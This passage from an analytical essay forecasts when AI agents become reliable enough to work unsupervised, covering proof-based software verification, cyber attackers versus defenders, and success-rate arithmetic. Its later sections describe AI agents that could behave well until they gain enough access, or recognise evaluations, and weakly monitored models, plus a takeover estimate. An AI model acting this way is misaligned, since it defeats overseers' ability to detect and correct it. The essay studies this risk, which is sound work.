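Until recently, such proofs took too much expert work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code for the project. Nobody could review that much by hand, so the result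 depends on the proof checker.

The guarantees are narrow. The proofs cover 239 test programs that feed data into the libraries (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They show that each program finishes normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They also assume a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of chip much less common than the x86 chips in most servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what two companies believe is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program of this kind running on Linux.

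A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down. An agent could prove that the web shop's order program never crashes, and the program could still charge every customer twice. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is describing correctly what the software should do and the conditions it will run in. They work for a company that sells this service, but CrowdStrike's crash supports their argument. Trying to prove that Falcon never reads past the end of its data should have exposed the missing value. But if the proof had assumed there were 21 values, as CrowdStrike's checker did, the faulty update would have passed.

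Proofs are therefore most useful for changing software, where mistakes do the most harm. They help much less with isolating machines or blocking accounts, because a proof checker needs an exact rule to check against, and nobody can write down exactly what separates an attacker's login from that of an employee working late.

### Who pays for the mistakes?

The same agent's failures can hurt a defender more than an attacker. Suppose the agent crashes one in every 1,000 machines it works on. An attacker who tries it on one machine at each of 1,000 companies loses one target. The crash may expose the attacker, but the victim pays for the broken machine. A company that runs the agent every day on 10,000 of its own machines loses ten a day, and one of them may be the server that takes payments.

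Attackers also skip the procedures that companies use to prevent such mistakes. Sophos describes defenders whose AI recommends a response within minutes, but the fix then needs a change request, a scheduled maintenance period and up to 48 hours. One attacker using commercial AI tools compromised more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries in five weeks.

Defenders also have an advantage, because they can test a fix on a copy of their own network before they install it. But attackers test their tools too. In May 2026 Sophos found about a dozen agents on a customer's network, developing malware and trying it against copies of Sophos's and CrowdStrike's products. The agents cut weeks of work to days, and their operator later used the results in ransomware attacks. The defender's copy should still be better, because it can include the whole network, while an attacker can usually copy only the products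 that the victim uses.

Defenders can also undo many actions. Reconnecting a laptop or unblocking an account takes minutes, so these actions are good ones to delegate. But operators may be unable to undo an action when they most need to. A computer that keeps restarting can't easily download a fix, and the NSA's systems did not come back up after patching.

Defenders' knowledge of their own network should help them avoid false alarms, but their agents need that information too. According to Sophos, most AI assistants in security start every session without any memory of earlier ones. Such an agent may have no record that an identical alert yesterday was harmless, or that blocking the same range of internet addresses last month cut off remote workers.

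A defender also gets more than one chance to notice an attack. Suppose the ten attack events in the earlier example all belong to one break-in. The company could make its detector less sensitive, so that it catches only 20% of attack events but flags just one harmless event in 100,000. That would cut false alarms from 1,000 a day to about ten, and the detector would still have an 89% chance of catching at least one of the ten events if its misses are independent. They may not be, because a careful attacker may be able to make all ten look harmless.

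### When waiting costs more

Defenders may also have to delegate because waiting is dangerous. In June 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA cut federal agencies' deadline for fixing the most dangerous flaws to three days, citing AI as one reason. That month, attackers exploited one flaw within 24 hours after someone published a working demonstration of it. Some attackers also use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes, so releasing a patch can help them.

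Suppose the web shop learns of such a flaw on Friday evening, and its developer is away until Monday. An agent could install the patch at once, but it would have a 2% chance of breaking the site, compared with 0.5% for the developer. A broken site would cost the shop $20,000. Each day without the patch carries a 1% chance of a break-in that costs $1 million. Using the agent adds $300 to the expected cost of breaking the site, while waiting three days adds about $30,000 to the expected cost of a break-in. The shop should therefore use the agent, even though it is four times as likely to break the site. A payment company that faced the same risk of a break-in but would lose $10 million if its system failed should wait for its developer, because using the agent would add $150,000 to the expected cost of a failure.

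An alarm is also more likely to be real during an attack. If 1,000 of the day's million events were attacks instead of ten, about half of the original detector's alarms would be real. According to the earlier table, the company could then let the detector isolate laptops and block accounts without further investigation. The company could set these wider permissions in advance and switch them on only during an attack. But it first has to be right that an attack is happening, and expecting one can lead to mistakes, as when the crew of the Vincennes expected an attack and shot down an airliner.

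Reliability may not be the main reason defenders have been cautious so far. In a survey cited by Sophos, only 6% of chief information security officers had AI agents in active use for security, though 39% were exploring them. Sophos argues that the models are capable enough but organisations aren't ready to use them. It has an interest in that view because it sells security services that use AI. Princeton's researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion about unsupervised agents. They may both be partly right. An agent that isolates laptops can be useful even if only a small share of its alarms are real, so slow procedures may well be the main obstacle there. Unreliability is a much better reason not to let an agent change live software, unless the company can limit the damage or prove the change correct.

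A company that lets an agent shut systems down automatically also gives attackers a new way to cause damage. An attacker who can't break into the web shop's order system might still set off enough alarms to make the shop's agent switch it off.

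## How should forecasts of AI risk account for reliability?

A criminal group can profit from an agent that fails 19 times in 20, while a hospital may be right to refuse one that fails once in 100. Agents will therefore not become ready to work unsupervised on a single date, though forecasts often give one. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia extended METR's trend in time horizons. They concluded that by 2028 agents should "work reliably" on tasks that take an expert a full day, and by 2034 on tasks that take a full year. The LessWrong post *measuring is not enough anymore* quotes them while arguing that the trend has probably drawn more investment into AI. If Grady and Huang extended METR's 50% horizon, agents would still fail at half of such tasks on the predicted dates. If they extended its 80% horizon, agents would fail at a fifth.

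### How much later does a higher success rate come?

Suppose agents have just reached a 50% success rate on some task. If their hazard rate is constant, they will succeed at the same task 99% of the time once their 50% horizon is ln(0.5) / ln(0.99), or 69, times the task's length. That takes 6.1 doublings. For any success rate *q*, the number of doublings is

*N* = log₂(ln 0.5 / ln *q*)

The lag is *N* times the doubling time. The last column of the table uses the falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) that Gus Hamilton fitted to METR's data, which means dividing *N* by 0.6.

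| Required success rate | Doublings after 50% | Lag if horizons double every 4 months | Lag if they double every 7 months | Lag at 4 months with a falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 7 months | 11 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 2.7 | 11 months | 19 months | 18 months |
| 99% | 6.1 | 24 months | 43 months | 41 months |
| 99.9% | 9.4 | 38 months | 66 months | 63 months |

The four-month column is closer to the recent trend. METR's October estimate of the doubling time was 129 days, or about 4.2 months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had already cut their estimates from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. At 129 days per doubling, the 99% lag is 26 months with a constant hazard and 43 with a falling one. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed tasks of about 17 hours half the time, so agents would complete such tasks 99% of the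 time by about June 2028 or November 2029.

The evidence slightly favours the later date. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was 5.6 times its 80% horizon, a gap of 2.5 doublings. A constant hazard predicts a gap of 1.6 doublings, and the falling hazard predicts 2.7. But the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is an unreliable guide to the 99% horizon. Jacob Hilton's hardest-part model predicts a gap of 2.0 doublings between 50% and 80%, but only 6.6 between 50% and 99%.

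The doubling time looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would change a 26-month lag by at most about two and a half months. The horizons were less stable, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction and shift every forecast date by about five months. METR also ignores people's failed attempts, and counting them made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, which would bring the forecast dates forward by about two months.

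The table assumes that horizons grow equally fast at every success rate. That seems roughly true at 50% and 80%, but nobody has measured the trend at 99%. If developers concentrated on reliability and the 99% horizon doubled every three months while the 50% horizon doubled every four, the 99% lag would fall from 24 months to 18, or from 41 to 31 with a falling hazard. The lag would be longer than the table shows if the slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues found on consistency also applied here.

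Some forecasters already use a stricter standard than a 50% success rate. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that agents were four years from succeeding at 80% of month-long tasks if their time horizons doubled every 170 days. The post suggests that automation might substantially speed up AI research around then. If research needed a 99% success rate instead, the same calculation would add 4.5 doublings, or about two years. A forecaster who doesn't explain the choice of success rate may therefore be leaving the forecast's most important assumption unjustified.

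### Do reliability and institutions slow adoption?

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, because new methods take time to become useful products and people and organisations take longer still to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. On this view, the doubling lag is only the first delay, because a hospital with a 99.9% reliable agent would still have to settle who is liable for its errors, train staff and persuade regulators.

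The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shifted its forecast sharply in the other direction in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define it as roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work.

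Lifland and colleagues' main evidence came from METR, which had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share were the same across that range, the AI-driven speed-up could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4 times.

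The group changed how it handles reliability twice during the year. In April its forecast for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, depended on the time horizon at 80% success. Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. By August the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon would be enough for full automation, or whether any finite horizon would be. In November the group relied mostly on the speed of research as a whole.

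A measured speed-up already reflects many failures, because an agent whose mistakes take more time to fix than its work saves won't speed anyone up. But when METR made its estimate, people were still choosing the tasks and discarding bad results, and a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to work without that supervision. The forecast therefore extrapolates from supervised agents to unsupervised ones, without separately estimating how reliable the unsupervised ones would need to be.

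Part of the disagreement is about which operators matter. An AI company can give its own agents a bigger role without waiting for a hospital regulator, and a failed experiment mostly wastes computing time. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, yet some researchers use up to $23,000 of agent computing a day. The company evidently finds agents worth running even when they fail more than half of such tasks, though the spending doesn't show how much of the work people review. So agents could do most of the work in a few AI companies while hospitals still tightly restrict them, and both sides would be partly right.

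They also disagree about facts, particularly whether progress on tasks that a program can check carries over to work that needs judgement. METR added open-ended tasks to its tests in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised by these results. OpenAI's results were just as uneven. Its agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

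*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80% success, horizons measured on benchmarks are 33 times as long as the same models' horizons on OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as on Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a forecast based on benchmarks would be about 20 months too early for this kind of work. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make a 20-month correction too small.

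That comparison is indirect because the horizons on the benchmark side were converted from models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, not measured by METR. Real requests can also be impossible, for example because a file is missing. If a fifth of them were impossible at every length, no real agent would have an 80% horizon. Naam also published almost nothing about Anthropic, which may be ahead of the others and hasn't released comparable data.

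The other factual dispute is how much AI is already speeding up research, and outsiders can't settle it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The AI Futures Project's earlier record doesn't settle the dispute either. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. They later revised that figure to about 75%. They now think the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario.

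A forecaster could reasonably accept the short timelines for AI research and still expect much slower delegation elsewhere. The METR estimate is a good reason to take 2027 seriously, but it comes from one company where failures do little harm and experts review the work, so it is of little use in predicting when a hospital should stop checking an agent.

### Why the limit could give way suddenly

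Delegation may grow in bursts even if agents improve steadily. If an agent's chance of failing is constant for each minute of work, every doubling of its 50% horizon roughly halves its failure rate on short tasks. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months. If some operators can tolerate one failure in 16 and others only one in 16,000, agents would take ten doublings, or about 40 months, to go from meeting the loosest requirement to meeting the strictest. If most operators need a rate between one in 100 and one in 400, agents would cover nearly that whole range in two doublings, or eight months. Many operators also buy the same few models, so a new release could meet all their requirements on the same day.

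Long tasks make the change more abrupt. Raising an agent's step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% raises its success rate on 400-step tasks from 2% to 67%. A company that tried the less accurate agent on its longest jobs would reasonably give up and might not try again for a year, by which time a new version could complete many of those jobs.

Delegation can also increase suddenly without a new model. A delay before deletions take effect, like Railway's, can raise the tolerable failure rate a thousandfold. A hosting company can add such a delay for all its customers in an afternoon, while agents would need more than three years at the current pace to become a thousand times more reliable. Better automatic checks have a similar but smaller effect. Forecasters who follow only model releases will miss these changes, which may account for much of the growth in delegation.

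Limits on delegation can return just as quickly. The US Air Force effectively took the Patriot missile system out of the Iraq war after it shot down two friendly aircraft, and a bad enough accident could make companies or regulators withdraw agents too. Such a withdrawal would be hard to predict from trends in success rates.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Greater reliability affects these risks differently, so a single forecast of "AI risk" can hide opposite trends.

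Misuse gets worse as agents become more reliable, because the operator wants the harm to happen. If an agent's success rate rises from 5% to 90%, an attacker with only one try becomes 18 times as likely to succeed, while one who can make 50 independent tries gains little because at least one was already likely to work. Forecasts based on today's high-volume cybercrime may therefore underestimate how much reliability would help spies, saboteurs and anyone else planning an attack that can't be repeated.

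As agents become more reliable, accidents may rise before they fall. Suppose agents fail at one job in ten, and operators let them do 1,000 jobs a day without supervision, resulting in 100 failures a day. When the failure rate drops to one in 100, operators trust agents with 50,000 jobs, and failures rise to 500. At one failure in 10,000 and a million jobs, failures fall back to 100. Failures increase for as long as each halving of the failure rate more than doubles the unsupervised work. Each failure may also do more harm, since operators will delegate more important jobs as their trust grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people have less chance to step in before an autonomous agent's failure causes harm, and that current techniques don't make failures rare enough for high-stakes settings. If operators delegate anyway, the period with the most failures could last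 for years.

The number of accidents might never peak if delegation grows slowly or reviewers stay as careful as they were, but usage data from Claude Code suggest that neither can be relied on.

Loss of control is the risk that an agent pursues goals its operator didn't intend and can't be stopped. Unreliability gives some protection, because a scheme with many steps is likely to fail at one of them, and the failure may expose it. That protection disappears as agents improve. An agent with bad goals that does excellent work will also gain permissions, just as an honest one would.

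By the rule of three, a thousand clean runs put the failure rate below 0.3% if failures are random, but they show much less about an agent that behaves well until it has enough access to gain from behaving badly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its own assessment the possibilities that models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes and that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

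Anthropic concluded in its Risk Report that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

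The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part, but made no redactions. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the risk is low partly because the models are limited, so the argument that risk is low weakens with each better model unless safeguards improve too.

Those limits were already uncertain. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged it probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate weeks-long frontier research projects. The model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success to pursue in an open-ended research task. However, the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. By November, METR still agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*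 (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Of the three risks, loss of control depends least on how widely businesses adopt agents. A few AI companies could hand most of their research to agents while everyone else still reviews each command, and a misaligned agent at one of those companies could influence the training of its successors. Forecasts of this risk should therefore track how much AI companies delegate, rather than wait for operators such as hospitals to trust agents. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment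 and security are much better.

### An illustrative forecast for three operators

The forecast below is illustrative, and its costs and exposure rates are invented. Each lag starts when agents first complete that operator's own task half the time. The forecast assumes a four-month doubling time, and its range runs from a constant hazard to a falling one.

| Operator and task | Required success rate | Likely lag | Main uncertainty |
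|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group breaking into any vulnerable company | 5% | 8 to 14 months *before* agents reach 50% | Access to good models without a supplier watching |
| Intelligence service breaking into one chosen network | 90% | 11 to 18 months after | How often defenders notice a failed try |
| Hospital security team installing fixes on live systems | 99.9% | 38 to 63 months after | Whether the hospital can undo a bad fix |

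Criminals can start using agents early because failures do them little harm. If they have to wait 6 to 10 months for open models to catch up, they start between eight months before agents reach 50% reliability and two months after. For many simple attacks, that date has probably passed.

The intelligence service's figure assumes that half of all failed attempts expose the operation. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would then have about a 95% chance of succeeding before the operation is exposed. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Britain's hardest test range suggest that the best agents may already be that reliable on unmonitored networks, but nobody has published a comparable result against an active security team. A service that believes a rival is ahead may also accept worse odds, as armed forces have when jamming left them no better option.

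Suppose that reviewing a fix costs the hospital $100 and catches 80% of failures, and that an uncaught failure costs $125,000 in cancelled appointments and overtime. The hospital can then skip review if no more than one fix in 1,000 fails. If each fix takes a person about an hour, projecting from Mythos Preview's April horizon suggests that agents will be that reliable between early 2028 and early 2030. If the hospital installed fixes on a few machines first and could reverse them quickly, a failure might cost $12,500. The hospital could then tolerate one failure in 100, which agents would reach between December 2026 and spring 2028. Real hospital systems are messier than METR's tasks, so both ranges are probably too early. A failure that could kill a patient would need a much stricter threshold, and the hospital shouldn't treat it as just another cost.

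If the criminals' and the hospital's tasks were equally hard, criminals could use agents four to six years before the hospital could safely let agents change its live systems. In the meantime, the hospital can use agents to sort alerts or draft fixes, but people will still have to approve the fixes while attacks get faster.

These observations would change the forecast:

- OpenAI reports a higher success rate on research tasks of two to four hours. If agents improve at the benchmark pace, the rate should rise from 46% to 80% by about June 2027 with a constant hazard, or November 2027 with a falling one. Much slower progress would support Naam.
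- An evaluator publishes horizons at 99% for short tasks. This would narrow the widest range in the table, because the hospital's lag depends so heavily on the shape of the hazard curve.
- Agents succeed repeatedly on a test network with a security team at work. The intelligence service's date would then move forward, possibly to the present.
- Open models catch up with the best closed ones sooner than expected, which would help criminals most.
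- Hospital software suppliers and hosting companies make changes reversible by default. Legitimate operators could then delegate much earlier with the models they have.
- Operators publish failures per 1,000 unsupervised jobs, along with the number of jobs. If the total number of failures keeps rising while the rate falls, accidents haven't peaked.
- METR's next reviews credit low risk to tested safeguards instead of limited capability. Until they do, a more reliable model should raise a forecaster's estimate of loss-of-control risk, even if it has fewer accidents.
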